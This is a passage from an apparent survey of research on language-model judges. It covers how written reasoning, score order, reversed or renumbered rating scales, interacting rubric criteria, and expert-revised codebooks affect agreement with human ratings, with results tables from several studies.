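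The tests used pairs of answers to the same request, each labelled with the answer that people preferred. They included 2,985 pairs from the RewardBench benchmark and 1,132 from MT-Bench on which the human judges were unanimous. The language models judged the pairs in three formats. In pointwise scoring, they gave each answer a score from 1 to 9 in a separate prompt. In pairwise scoring, they scored both answers in one prompt, and in pairwise ranking they only named the better answer. A model earned one point for favouring the answer people preferred, half a point for a tie and nothing for favouring the other.

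Wang and colleagues compared two ways of getting a result from each judgement. One takes the mode, the most likely score, which is the number a judge normally prints. The other takes the mean, weighting every possible score by its probability, as G-Eval does. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons, mainly because it breaks ties. In pointwise scoring without reasoning, the modes tied on 17% of the RewardBench pairs for GPT-4o and 35% for Llama. On those tied pairs, the mean's accuracy was 72% for GPT-4o and 69% for Llama.

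In the two scoring formats, judges without reasoning did better in 30 of 40 comparisons when the researchers used the mean. The accuracy of pointwise scoring on RewardBench, in per cent, shows how much the effect depended on the model and on the way of reading the score:

| Judge | Mean, with reasoning | Mean, without | Most likely score, with reasoning | Most likely score, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
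| GPT-4o | 87.4 | 88.0 | 85.1 | 84.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.7 | 79.3 | 69.6 | 72.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 63.8 | 72.1 | 60.4 | 62.7 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 64.6 | 75.2 | 64.3 | 66.0 |

Removing the written reasoning raised average accuracy by 6.5 percentage points when the rating was the mean of the model's probability distribution over scores, but by only 1.4 points when it was the most likely score. Most of the harm from reasoning therefore came from losing information about the distribution that a printed score doesn't contain.

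GPT-4o did slightly better without reasoning on RewardBench and slightly better with it on MT-Bench (83.6% against 83.2%, using the mean). Ten of the 40 comparisons used GPT-4o. Six of these favoured no reasoning, three favoured reasoning and one was a tie, so the main result comes mostly from the small models.

The study also measured agreement with human preferences rather than expert grades, and considered only which of the two scores was higher. It shows that reasoning can blur fine distinctions between texts, but not whether reasoning moves a score closer to the one an expert would give. Wang and colleagues used only one reasoning prompt for each format, and a better prompt might have done less harm.

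In pairwise ranking, reasoning helped the small judges. Using the mean, Prometheus was right on 75.4% of the MT-Bench pairs with an explanation and 33.4% without one, which is worse than guessing. Results for GPT-4o were again mixed, with reasoning lowering accuracy on RewardBench from 90.5% to 88.6% but raising it on MT-Bench from 85.9% to 87.3%. Wang and colleagues believe that comparing two texts requires a stronger judge, so small models gain more from reasoning than they lose in detail.

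### How reasoning can erase a small difference

The proposed mechanism is that reasoning narrows the judge's score distribution. Suppose a judge without reasoning assigns these probabilities to two essays:

| | Score 3 | Score 4 | Score 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay A | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 4.2 |
| Essay B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 3.8 |

The most likely score is 4 for both, so the printed scores tie. The means still put essay A ahead.

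Now suppose the judge reasons first and writes that each essay's argument is clear but has minor gaps, which fits the description of a 4. This text makes a 4 almost certain by the time the judge gives a score. If the probability of a 4 is 0.99 for both essays and the rest is split evenly between 3 and 5, both mean scores are 4.0 and the difference between them disappears.

Wang and colleagues found that reasoning narrowed the distribution of scores for both GPT-4o and Llama in every format. In GPT-4o's pointwise scores on RewardBench, the average standard deviation of the distribution fell from 0.103 without reasoning to 0.039 with it, after scores were rescaled to run from 0 to 1. On the original scale, it fell from about 0.8 points to 0.3.

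In the essay example, the judge's uncertainty now lies in which reasoning it writes. On another run, it might write about a strong counterargument in essay A and give a 5. Averaging the scores from many runs could therefore bring the difference back. Wang and colleagues used a single chain of reasoning per judgement and did not test this. Chiang and Lee averaged 20 answers, which may partly explain why reasoning did well in their experiment.

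A narrower distribution does harm only if the lost spread carried useful information. If essay B cites a false statistic that the judge detects only by checking each claim, reasoning might move the essay's score to a confident and correct 2. Wang and colleagues note that the same narrowing improves results on numerical problems, where each question has one answer.

When GPT-4o ranked whole lists of answers on MT-Bench, its rankings were 86.8% accurate if it produced them directly and 83.7% accurate if it first wrote out a comparison of every pair. Narrowing does not explain this loss, because both figures use only the printed output. Errors in the intermediate comparisons may have carried over into the final list.

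### Pairwise studies in which reasoning helped

Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, tested three small versions of Qwen3, a model from Alibaba with a "thinking" mode that users can switch on or off. In this mode the model writes a long chain of reasoning before its answer. The judges chose the better answer in each RewardBench pair and saw every pair in both orders. Thinking raised accuracy by about ten percentage points on average at each model size:

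| Model size (parameters) | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 64.0 → 83.0 | 44.5 → 46.6 | 47.8 → 48.1 | 51.5 → 70.3 |
| 1.7 billion | 86.5 → 93.0 | 46.6 → 60.1 | 71.6 → 71.7 | 65.8 → 86.9 |
| 4 billion | 95.1 → 96.1 | 60.1 → 78.8 | 84.2 → 87.7 | 77.1 → 96.1 |

The gains from thinking were large on the Reasoning tasks (mathematics and programming), where a judge can find an error by working through the answer. The smallest model still did worse than chance on Chat Hard and Safety, so thinking did not make up for a lack of basic ability. Thinking also made the 4-billion-parameter model more consistent, raising the share of its verdicts that stayed the same when the answers were swapped from 83% to 91%.

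On the Safety tasks, a written rubric helped more than thinking. With a rubric and no thinking, accuracy was 95.3% for the largest model and 84.5% for the middle one, but only 44.0% for the smallest. Jayarao and colleagues attribute the rubric's advantage to the task, because judging safety means applying a policy, and the rubric spelled out what a correct refusal looks like and when a refusal is excessive. They report no results for a judge with both the rubric and the thinking mode, so the experiment does not show whether the two benefits add up.

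The apparent conflict between these findings and those of Wang and colleagues, who used the same benchmark, mostly disappears when the format is the same. In their experiment, a brief explanation lowered Llama's accuracy from 81.9% to 70.2% in pointwise scoring of the Reasoning tasks, but in pairwise ranking Llama did better with the explanation (78.3%) than without it (64.6%). The kind of reasoning also differed, because Qwen3 had been trained in long reasoning, whereas the judges in the earlier experiment wrote only a short explanation on request.

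Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, measured consistency without human labels. Their test, Sage, has 650 questions with six answers each, and the judge compares every pair of answers to a question in both orders. One measure is the share of pairs for which the judge's verdict on the two answers changes when their order is swapped. The other is the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change for the six answers to form a consistent ranking.

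The researchers tested one model, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, at low, medium and high reasoning effort. Consistency improved from low to high, but they describe the gain as minor. They report a larger gain when a judge wrote one rubric for each question and applied it to every pair of answers. This lowered the first measure of inconsistency by 16.1% and the second by 11.0%. They argue that without a fixed rubric, a judge's criteria change depending on which two answers it is comparing.

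Having judges write more argument did not reliably make them more consistent. When Feng and colleagues had several copies of one model debate each pair in different roles, the smaller of two Qwen3 models became much less consistent, with its share of inconsistent pairs on the hard version of the test rising from 0.39 to 0.65. The larger model's share fell from 0.65 to 0.52.

Sage measures a judge's consistency rather than its accuracy, but less consistent models also tended to make more errors. Across 13 models, the share of inconsistent pairs had a Spearman correlation of 0.89 with errors on pairs that had correct labels. This supports using consistency to compare models, but it does not prove that more reasoning made gpt-oss-120b more accurate.

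### Examples with expert reasoning

*A Chain-of-Thought Prompting Approach with LLMs for Evaluating Students' Formative Assessment Responses* tests whether scored examples help GPT-4 more when they include reasoning. GPT-4 scored middle-school students' answers to three questions about a flawed diagram of rainwater runoff. Both prompts contained four or five sample answers with scores, and one also included reasoning written by the researchers for each sample. With that prompt, GPT-4 wrote its own reasoning in the same style, so the two conditions differ in both the examples and the output.

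The table gives the quadratic weighted kappa with the human scores for each point that a student could earn:

| Question and point | Scores only | Scores with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 1: meaning of arrow size | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| 2: arrow direction | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 2: scientific reasoning about direction | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| 2: arrow size | 0.39 | 0.77 |
| 2: scientific reasoning about size | 0.79 | 0.55 |
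| 3: runoff direction | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| 3: scientific reasoning about direction | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| 3: arrow size | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| 3: scientific reasoning about size | 1.00 | 0.64 |

With written reasoning, agreement rose on five points and fell on four, and the average rose only from 0.72 to 0.73. The two large gains were on question 2, where the human scorers had found it hardest to agree, and the reasoning may have clarified what counted as a correct answer. On two other points, examples without reasoning already gave perfect agreement, so adding reasoning could not improve it.

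Most of these changes are uncertain because the test set had at most about 54 answers per question. The fall in kappa from 1.00 to 0.64 on the last point came from about three answers. Few students earned that point, so each error had a large effect on kappa.

Detailed reasoning in the examples can mislead a judge. When the examples became too specific, GPT-4 sometimes treated the word "because" as proof of scientific reasoning. The researchers then added examples that corrected common mistakes, and kappa for the total score reached 0.87 on question 2 and 0.90 on question 3. That prompt had nine or ten examples instead of five, so the improvement may be due as much to the number of examples as to the reasoning in them.

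Kubesch, Huber and Havas (2026), in *Evaluating Austrian A-Level German Essays with Large Language Models*, used Llama 3.3 70B to grade school-leaving essays from 2023 and 2024 with the official national rubric, on a scale from 1 (best) to 5 (fail). The model first graded three sample exams, one very good, one average and one failed, and received the correct grades after each guess. Adding an instruction to reason raised the share of final grades that exactly matched the human grade from 25.7% to 32.8%, but lowered weighted kappa from 0.40 to 0.23.

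With written reasoning, a model can give the correct grade more often and still have a lower weighted kappa if its errors are larger, because weighted kappa penalizes large errors most. A school that wants to avoid serious errors would then prefer the version without reasoning, even though it is right less often.

The trial is weak evidence for either version. Kubesch and colleagues ran the reasoning prompt only once, and only one person had graded each exam. The two runs also may not have covered the same exams, because the published percentages correspond to whole numbers of exams if the reasoning run had 58 and the other run had 101. If so, the reasoning run had exact matches on 19 of 58 exams and the other run on 26 of 101, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

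### Reasons before or after the score

Written reasons can improve a score by influencing it only if they come before it. In *LLM as a Scorer*, Chen, Chu and Nakayama (2024) used four versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to test whether the order matters. The models rated 25 sets of conversations from 1 (no problems) to 10 (severe problems), and the prompts differed only in the requested output. With one output format, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 averaged 3.26 when the score came first and 5.34 when the reasons came first. The November 2023 version's averages hardly differed, at 7.69 and 7.54.

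The prompt included special rules, such as giving more weight to the number of problems than to their impact. When the researchers removed these rules for one set of conversations, the gap between the two orders shrank, so writing the reasons first may have led the model to apply the rules more fully. The experiment shows that ratings from two prompts with identical criteria can differ by two points on a ten-point scale. It included no human ratings, so it does not show which order was more accurate.

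*Leveraging LLMs for Dialogue Quality Measurement* (Jia, Komma and colleagues, 2024) compared asking for the analysis before the rating with asking for it afterward. Falcon 7B, a small open-weight model, rated conversations with an Amazon assistant. The Spearman correlation with human ratings was 0.23 when the analysis came first and 0.10 when the rating came first. With the rating first, the model rated nearly every conversation unsatisfactory, and its explanation did not always fit its score.

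The analysis-first prompt also told the model to consider the user's goal, the user's feedback and the system's responses, while the other prompt did not. The gain could come from these added instructions as much as from the order. Chiang and Lee kept the criteria the same in their experiment. Writing the analysis first gave the higher Pearson correlation on seven of eight qualities, but they did not consider the difference significant.

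Do, Ryu and Lee (2025), in *Teach-to-Reason with Scoring*, used Llama 3.1 70B to write reasons for scores that people had already given to essays. They then trained a much smaller model to produce a score first and then a reason. Its scores matched human scores more closely than those of the same model trained on scores alone. Since the reason comes after the score, the benefit must come from what the model learned in training. The result therefore provides little evidence about how to prompt a model without such training.

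Recent prompts place the reasoning either before or after the verdict. In *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (2026), the judge fills in a form with at most 25 words of reasoning and then a verdict. One of the formats in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) requires the verdict before the explanation.

### Models that reason by default

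Many current models reason before they answer even when the prompt does not ask them to. Experiments from 2026 mostly vary how much these models reason. None of those described here adds or removes user-written reasoning steps while leaving the model's own reasoning on, so they offer only indirect evidence on whether such steps still help.

In the experiment closest to this topic, Thieffry and Martinc (2026, *Assessing Readability with LLMs*) asked five open-weight models to assign English and Slovenian texts to reading levels, such as school grades. Models without a reasoning mode either gave the level at once or wrote an analysis first. Models with a reasoning mode reasoned as they had been trained to. The researchers also tried using one request to produce an analysis and a second to choose the level from it. They report that both requested and built-in reasoning significantly improved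 results over direct answers.

This is good evidence that reasoning can improve a rating on a fixed scale, not only a choice between two texts. However, the comparison favours reasoning in one respect. Thieffry and Martinc used the most likely level throughout, because after reasoning nearly all the probability lies on one level and taking the mean adds nothing. A direct answer spreads the probability over several levels, and the researchers did not test whether using its mean would have narrowed the gap.

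For models that already reason, the benefit of more reasoning depends on the model. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) includes a test of Gemini 3.1 Pro on 200 proofs. Switching to the high setting increased its reasoning from 2,400 to about 10,400 tokens per proof and the cost from $7 to $29. Its agreement on which proofs should pass was 84.0% at both settings. Ten verdicts changed, but the changes cancelled out. On another sample of proofs, gpt-oss-120b improved from 72% at its lowest effort to 84% at its highest.

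More reasoning also had little overall effect on moral verdicts, which have no answer key. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compares five leading models with thinking on and off. Agreement among the models (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.78 in one mode and 0.79 in the other. On the 21 scenarios that the models disagreed about most, alpha rose from 0.08 to 0.23 with thinking, but this was not conclusive after correction for multiple tests. The average amount of reasoning ranged from 33 tokens per answer for Claude to 2,639 for Qwen3.5, so the thinking setting was not equivalent across models.

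Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, found that reasoning effort had little effect on average scores when models usually had an official answer to grade against. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 graded answers to 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams at low, medium and high effort. The models had official answers for most questions and, for many, detailed scoring criteria too. Raising the effort from low to high changed the average score by 0.001 of full marks for Luna and 0.004 for Sonnet 5. Repeated scores became steadier, though, with Luna's standard deviation falling from 0.080 to 0.038. Two stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, were just as insensitive to effort.

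Lin had no human graders and instead tested the judges on blank answer sheets and the official answers. The judges gave the blank sheets zero every time and the official answers an average of 99% of full marks. This confirms that they used the ends of the scale correctly, but the quality of the scores in between remains untested. The lowest reasoning setting was low effort, so the study did not test judges without reasoning.

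Effort mattered again when Lin removed both the official answer and the criteria from 12 of the questions. Scores rose by 0.074 of full marks, and the intraclass correlation among the judges fell to 0.63, from 0.89 with the official answer but no criteria. Effort probably mattered here because a judge without an answer key must work out what a good answer contains, and reasoning helps it do so. Essays and clinical notes rarely have an official answer, so the finding that effort makes no difference may not apply to them.

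## Experiments that change the criteria and keep the rated text fixed

An expert's criteria determine a rating only if the rating changes when the criteria do. Suppose a chatbot's answer meets the criterion "advises the patient to see a doctor within a day". If a researcher changes the criterion to "does not advise the patient to see a doctor within a day" and keeps the answer the same, an LLM judge that applies the criterion should switch from "met" to "not met". If the researcher changes only the wording or numbering of the criteria and keeps their meaning, the rating should stay the same. Neither test requires a known correct rating, so researchers can use both on answers that experts disagree on how to rate.

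Some judges fail these tests. But researchers have raised judges' agreement with human ratings by rewriting the criteria, which could not happen if the criteria had no effect on the judges' ratings.

### Reversed criteria on HealthBench

Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, reversed criteria from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, each with its own clinician-written criteria. They sampled 1,000 conversations, with answers from two small models, Gemma 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Another small model, Mistral 7B, rewrote the criteria to mean the opposite, and the researchers inspected the pairs by hand. A single judge, Qwen2.5 7B, then gave a yes-or-no verdict on each answer under both the original and the reversed criterion.

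| Verdicts on the two versions | Gemma's answers | Llama's answers |
|---|---|---|
| One "met", one "not met" (as expected) | 168 (16.8%) | 322 (32.2%) |
| "Met" both times | 8 (0.8%) | 31 (3.1%) |
| "Not met" both times | 824 (82.4%) | 646 (64.7%) |

In nearly all the failures, the judge decided that the answer met neither the original criterion nor the reversed one. For Gemma's answers, it rejected at least 87% of the original criteria and at least 87% of the reversed ones. When it accepted one version, it almost always rejected the other.

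Badly reversed criteria could explain part of this result. A model asked to reverse "advises the patient to see a doctor within a day" might write "tells the patient they don't need to see a doctor". An answer that discusses only painkillers meets neither version, so a judge would be right to say "not met" twice. A person checking whether the meaning had changed direction could easily approve such a pair. Nobody knows how many of the 1,000 pairs were like this.

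The judge may also have been too weak for the task. In another test, Bagaria and colleagues kept the criterion fixed and had Mistral 7B write two answers to each conversation, one to satisfy the criterion and one to violate it. Over 493 pairs, the judge got both verdicts right in 37.7% of cases and both wrong in 17.8%, and gave the two answers the same verdict in the rest. Random guessing would get both right in about 25% of cases. Some of the judge's apparent errors may be due to Mistral's answers not satisfying or violating the criterion as instructed. Bagaria and colleagues argue that limited ability is not the cause, but they tested only one judge, a small model from 2024, so their results cannot rule out that explanation.

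The ratings may also reflect a general impression of quality, with the judge marking seemingly poor answers "not met" whatever the criterion was. This would fit the difference between the two columns of the table if Gemma's answers were worse than Llama's. But poor answers also tend to cover less, so they meet fewer criteria of any kind, including badly reversed ones. The table alone cannot separate these explanations. A constant tendency toward giving "not met" is less likely, because in the test with two answers the judge accepted both in 107 pairs and rejected both in 112.

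Bagaria and colleagues also trained a small classifier to predict the judge's verdict from the criterion, without the conversation or the answer. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on "met" and "not met" verdicts, was 80% for Gemma's answers, 82% for Llama's, and 87% and 88% for those of two medical models. Guessing would give 50%. Criteria that the judge marked "not met" were longer on average and more often contained words such as "not" and "fail".

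The classifier could have succeeded even if the judge read the answers, because some criteria, such as giving an exact dose, are hard for any small model to meet. A teacher who knows a class well could likewise predict many exam marks from the questions alone. The researchers ran the reversal tests because difficulty could explain the classifier's results.

### Renumbered scales

Renumbering a scale avoids the problem of badly reversed criteria, because the definition of good work stays the same. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) flipped scales so that 1 meant excellent and 5 meant very poor. They converted the scores back by subtracting them from 6, or from 11 on a ten-point scale. If a judge relies only on what the numbers mean, its converted score for a text should match its score on the original scale. Seven judges scored one text at a time, and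 the prompts required them to write their reasoning before the score.

Judges do not always repeat their own scores, even at the least random setting. The researchers therefore ran the original prompt twice and calculated

$$\Delta = A_{\text{repeat}} - A_{\text{reversed}}$$

where each A is the share of texts that received exactly the same score in two runs. A_repeat compares the two runs of the original prompt, and A_reversed compares an original run with the converted scores from the reversed scale. These are the results of six judges on news summaries:

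| Judge | Same scale twice | Original and reversed scale | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.901 | 0.652 | 0.249 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.977 | 0.808 | 0.169 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.782 | 0.705 | 0.077 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.796 | 0.755 | 0.042 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.862 | 0.819 | 0.042 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.806 | 0.779 | 0.027 |

Reversing the scale affected Gemma 4 four times as much as GPT-5.4, although about 81% of each model's scores were unchanged by the reversal. The repeat run reveals the difference, because Gemma 4 reproduces its scores almost perfectly when the scale stays the same, while GPT-5.4 is less consistent. Across all seven judges and five sets of texts, Δ was above zero in 34 of 35 combinations and above 0.02, the researchers' threshold for a meaningful effect, in 30.

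A further check on GPT-4o mini shows that the disagreement between the two scales is systematic. The model gave the same score 90% of the time when it used the normal scale twice and 87% of the time when it used the reversed scale twice, but scores from the two scales agreed only 65% of the time. A test-retest study with only one of the scales would have found the model fairly consistent and missed this disagreement.

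The effect was usually smallest when the judge could check the text against a source. Six of the seven judges were least affected when rating whether a summary's facts matched the article, and most affected when rating its coherence or relevance. Kim and colleagues suggest that a judge must build its own standard for qualities like coherence, so the numbers can influence it more. They offer this only as a hypothesis, because safety, which has fairly explicit criteria, was among the most affected qualities on another set of texts.

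Part of the effect may come from contradictions in the prompts. The standard prompt for summaries tells the judge to assign "5 (top score)" only when it can hardly find a flaw. If this line stayed in the reversed version, the prompt contradicted itself, and a judge could follow it and still give the wrong score. The prompt for a set of texts where each score has its own description may have the same problem, because it calls its reference answer an example of a 5.

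The researchers also averaged the scores from the two scales, which raised agreement with human ratings in 13 of 14 comparisons with a single score. However, the mixed average was not clearly better than both same-scale averages of two scores in any of 20 settings, so most of the benefit probably came from using two ratings instead of one. All the prompts required reasoning, so the experiment shows that written reasoning does not remove the influence of the numbers, but it cannot show whether reasoning reduces that influence.

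### Criteria that interfere with each other

Expert rubrics usually contain several criteria, and having a judge apply them all in one request is cheaper. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) tests whether the verdict on one criterion depends on which others are in the prompt. The judges were Llama 3.1 8B and three sizes of Qwen3. They received either one criterion per request or up to ten together, and wrote a short analysis of each criterion before giving a verdict or score.

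On HealthBench, Qwen3 32B gave the same verdict on 88.7% of criteria whether it judged them alone or together, and Llama 3.1 8B did so on 73.3%. Every verdict stayed the same in only 36% of conversations for Qwen3 32B and 8% for Llama. These lower figures are consistent with the first two, since ten independent verdicts that each have an 88.7% chance of staying the same would all do so only 30% of the time. Chance variation explains little of the change, because each model gave the same verdict at least 98% of the time when the researchers repeated the same prompt.

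Graded scores were less stable than yes-or-no verdicts. On scientific answers scored from 0 to 4, Qwen3 32B gave only 72% of criteria the same score when it rated them alone as when it rated them together. The average gap between the two scores grew from 0.20 points with two criteria in the prompt to 0.36 with eight. Changing the order of the criteria, or adding irrelevant ones from other conversations, also changed scores.

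In one example, the written reasoning changed along with the score. Qwen3 14B rated the factual support of the same answer about business ethics twice. When it judged this criterion alone, it wrote that the concept was accurate but lacked a citation, and gave a 3 out of 5. When it judged this criterion alongside two others in the same request, it wrote that the answer provided no factual evidence at all, and gave a 2.

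Judging each criterion separately is not necessarily more accurate. On HealthBench, two of the four judges agreed with GPT-4.1 more often when they applied all the criteria together. Qwen3 8B, for example, agreed 77.3% of the time when it applied the criteria together and 72.9% when it applied each one alone. Related criteria can provide useful context, such as when one makes clear what another leaves out. However, GPT-4.1's verdicts are a weak standard of accuracy because it is also a language model.

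The researchers reduced the interference by training each judge to write the same analysis of a criterion when it sees all the criteria together as when it sees that criterion alone. For Qwen3 14B, agreement between judging the criteria together and judging them separately rose from 87.4% to 90.3% on HealthBench and from 76.8% to 90.0% on the scientific answers. For Qwen3 32B, agreement did not improve on HealthBench. Users who cannot train the judge can put each criterion in a separate request, as Autorubric does, but this costs more.

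Interference may be weaker with stronger judges. In a study of checklists with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) found that only 2.1% to 3.5% of yes-or-no answers changed when the same question appeared in a longer or shorter list. Up to 3.2% changed when the same list was repeated. The Claude and Qwen3 results do not directly contradict each other, because the tasks differed and the Claude experiment did not include questions judged alone.

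### Hand-written and generated checks

In the main experiment of Asgari and colleagues' *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, the criteria almost completely controlled a judge's verdicts. The researchers invented 12 cloud computing systems with known security weaknesses and wrote 24 correct and 48 flawed reports about them. For each system, they used either six yes-or-no checks that a researcher wrote to fit the planted flaws or twelve that Claude Opus 5.5 generated from a description of the system. A report passed only if every answer was "yes".

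Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 95.8% of the correct reports with the hand-written checks and 4.2% with the generated checks. It caught every flawed report with both sets. Replacing it as the judge with the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 or the larger Opus 5.5 changed the pass rate for correct reports by only about four percentage points.

Correct reports failed the generated checks mostly because the checks required things outside the task. One check, for instance, required the report to recommend disabling anonymous access, although the reports only had to describe weaknesses. The judge applied this requirement as written. It failed nearly all the correct reports under the generated list and passed nearly all of them under the other, which a judge relying on its general impression of the reports would not have done.

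The rule for combining the answers also affects how many correct reports pass. If a report must pass all ten checks, and each check independently fails 5% of correct reports by mistake, only about 60% (0.95¹⁰) of correct reports pass. In another set of generated checks, allowing each report one "no" raised the share of correct reports that passed from 5.6% to 69.4%, with no change in the judge's answers.

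The choice of judge mattered much more when the criteria were vague. The researchers had the three Claude models rate reports from 1 to 5 on general qualities such as completeness, and passed only reports with top scores. Haiku passed 12.5% of the correct reports, Sonnet 56.2% and Opus 79.2%. With no criteria at all, every judge passed every correct report, but Sonnet also passed every report that had missed a security weakness. Where the criteria leave gaps, the ratings seem to depend on the model's own standards.

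The effect of the checks was similar but smaller on texts that people had labelled. On answers and summaries from RAGTruth, a collection with marked factual errors, Sonnet passed 81% of the faithful texts when it gave a free verdict and 41% when it used ten generated checks. About half of the faithful answers to questions failed one check, which prohibited inferences beyond what the source directly supports. The annotators had accepted such inferences, since answering a question from several passages requires some. When the researchers joined the same ten checks into a paragraph and asked for one overall verdict, Sonnet passed 75% of the faithful texts.

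This comparison does not show that human criteria are always better. The researcher who wrote the checks knew which flaws to expect, and the checks missed every report that left out a real weakness of another kind. All the judges were Claude models, so other models might differ more.

Opus made the hand-written checks worse when it revised them over four rounds. The share of correct reports that passed fell from 97% to 6% in one run and 11% in another, largely because Opus added requirements such as advice on repairs. When Opus was given 36 reports with correct pass-or-fail labels and revised the generated checks, that share rose from 6% to more than 80%, and the checks still caught the flawed reports.

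Later reviews without labels undid part of this improvement. The labelled reports had led Opus to add a check on whether the report mentions every other real weakness, but it later deleted this check as vague in most cases. The share of unexpected omissions that the judge caught then fell from 100% to 25% in one run and 8% in another. Of the 186 checks that models deleted across all these reviews, 78 had each been the only check to catch at least one flawed report.

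### Codebooks rewritten from human ratings

Human ratings can improve a codebook, the written guide raters follow, even when the raters never explained their ratings. In *Through the Judge's Eyes*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) had a reasoning model rate each text up to 16 times and kept the first chain of reasoning that ended in the human rating. They used this reasoning as a stand-in for what the rater might have thought, and rewrote the codebook based on it.

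A model wrote new instructions by summarizing the common steps in ten chains of reasoning per rating level. To rewrite the scale, it extracted short criticisms, such as that a plot lacked coherence, from 50 chains per level. The researchers grouped similar criticisms, picked the most typical ones, and had a model write new score descriptions from them.

One codebook for rating short stories originally described a complexity score of 2 as "somewhat simple with few elaborate elements". In the new version, judges had to identify characters, events and themes first, and then assess how well the story developed and connected them. A story now earned a 2 if it had few elements and these were underdeveloped, fragmented or disconnected. With the original codebook, Claude Sonnet 4 gave a 1 and DeepSeek V3.1 gave a 3 to a story that people had rated 2. With the new one, both models gave it a 2.

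The researchers tested the codebooks on eight rating tasks, each with four models as judges (the two above, plus Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5). They measured agreement with human ratings using Kendall's tau, the share of text pairs that two sets of ratings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Average tau rose from 0.316 to 0.361 with codebooks based on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, and to 0.341 with reasoning from gpt-oss-120b. If ties are ignored, the larger gain means the judges ordered about 68% of pairs as people did, up from 66%.

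| Task | Original codebook | Rewritten (DeepSeek-R1) | Rewritten (gpt-oss-120b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story complexity | 0.428 | 0.512 | 0.401 |
| Story engagement | 0.303 | 0.380 | 0.391 |
| Student essays | 0.421 | 0.491 | 0.459 |
| Summary consistency | 0.166 | 0.188 | 0.177 |
| Summary fluency | 0.142 | 0.192 | 0.190 |
| Translation | 0.347 | 0.368 | 0.356 |
| Chatbot correctness | 0.354 | 0.370 | 0.378 |
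| Chatbot helpfulness | 0.366 | 0.390 | 0.376 |

Tau rose in 15 of 16 comparisons, but only six of the gains were statistically significant. The DeepSeek-R1 codebooks also brought scores closer to the human ratings, lowering the average squared error from 2.03 to 1.65. Average agreement among the four judges, measured by intraclass correlation, rose from 0.580 to 0.621. For story engagement it fell from 0.883 to 0.810, even though the judges' agreement with people improved. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a bias the judges shared under the original codebook had inflated their agreement with each other.

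The researchers also tested the two parts of the new codebooks separately. New instructions helped more with chatbot correctness (0.374, against 0.359 for new score descriptions), while new descriptions helped more with summary consistency (0.185, against 0.168 for new instructions). The researchers attribute this difference to gaps in the original codebooks. The chatbot codebook had a detailed scale but no procedure, and the summary codebook had no detailed scale.

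These gains are good evidence that judges respond to the content of criteria, since the judges and texts stayed the same. They do not show that the reconstructed reasoning matched what the raters thought, because a model can reach the same rating for different reasons. The new codebooks also drew on hundreds of human ratings that the original prompts did not contain. For stories, summaries and translations, the researchers removed the texts whose human ratings varied most, so the results provide little evidence about the most disputed cases.

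### Expert effort directed to disagreements

Experts can instead explain their judgements directly, but their time is scarce. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, used disagreement between models to choose which cases experts should explain. The task was to label what tutors do in transcripts of mathematics lessons, with 29 kinds of tutoring move and a "none" option. Six models from different companies, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, applied an early codebook to 6,595 tutor utterances and wrote a rationale for each label. For each utterance u, the researchers measured disagreement as

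$$D(u) = \frac{-\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c}{\log_2 n}$$

where p_c is the share of models that chose label c and n is the number of models. The result is 0 if all the models agree and 1 if each chooses a different label. If three models choose one label, two choose another and one chooses a third, D is 0.56.

Two education experts then gave feedback in three ways. They edited a model's proposed changes to the codebook, answered a model's questions about unclear rules, and labelled disputed utterances and explained their choices. Each expert labelled 60 utterances in just under three hours, without seeing the models' labels. GPT-5.6 Sol used the feedback to revise the codebook.

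The researchers tested each codebook by having the six models label 4,032 other utterances, combining their labels, and comparing the results with labels that the experts had agreed on:

| Codebook | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Early codebook | 53.4% |
| Revised by a model without experts | 53.1% |
| Experts edited the model's proposals (better version) | 53.7% |
| Experts answered questions (best version) | 60.5% |
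| Experts labelled disputed cases and gave reasons | 64.9% |
| Experts' own codebook after six months | 57.8% |

The benefit was largest where the models had disagreed most. On the ten most disputed labels, weighted F1, an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1, rose from 0.295 with the early codebook to 0.568 with the one based on labelled cases. With the experts' own codebook, it was 0.429. As in Asgari and colleagues' experiment, judgements on particular cases helped, but a model's unaided review did not. Disputed cases show where the experts draw a boundary, which a model cannot work out from an ambiguous codebook.

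The comparison overstates how much three hours of expert time can achieve. Before giving this feedback, the experts had spent six months labelling transcripts and discussing their disagreements. They produced the test labels during those months, so their explanations and the labels reflected the same understanding. Experts new to the project might give less useful reasons. He and colleagues studied one project with two experts, and the models chose between categories rather than scores. The method may work differently for a rubric where experts disagree about whether an essay deserves a 3 or a 4.

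## Experiments on whether the stated reasons produced the rating

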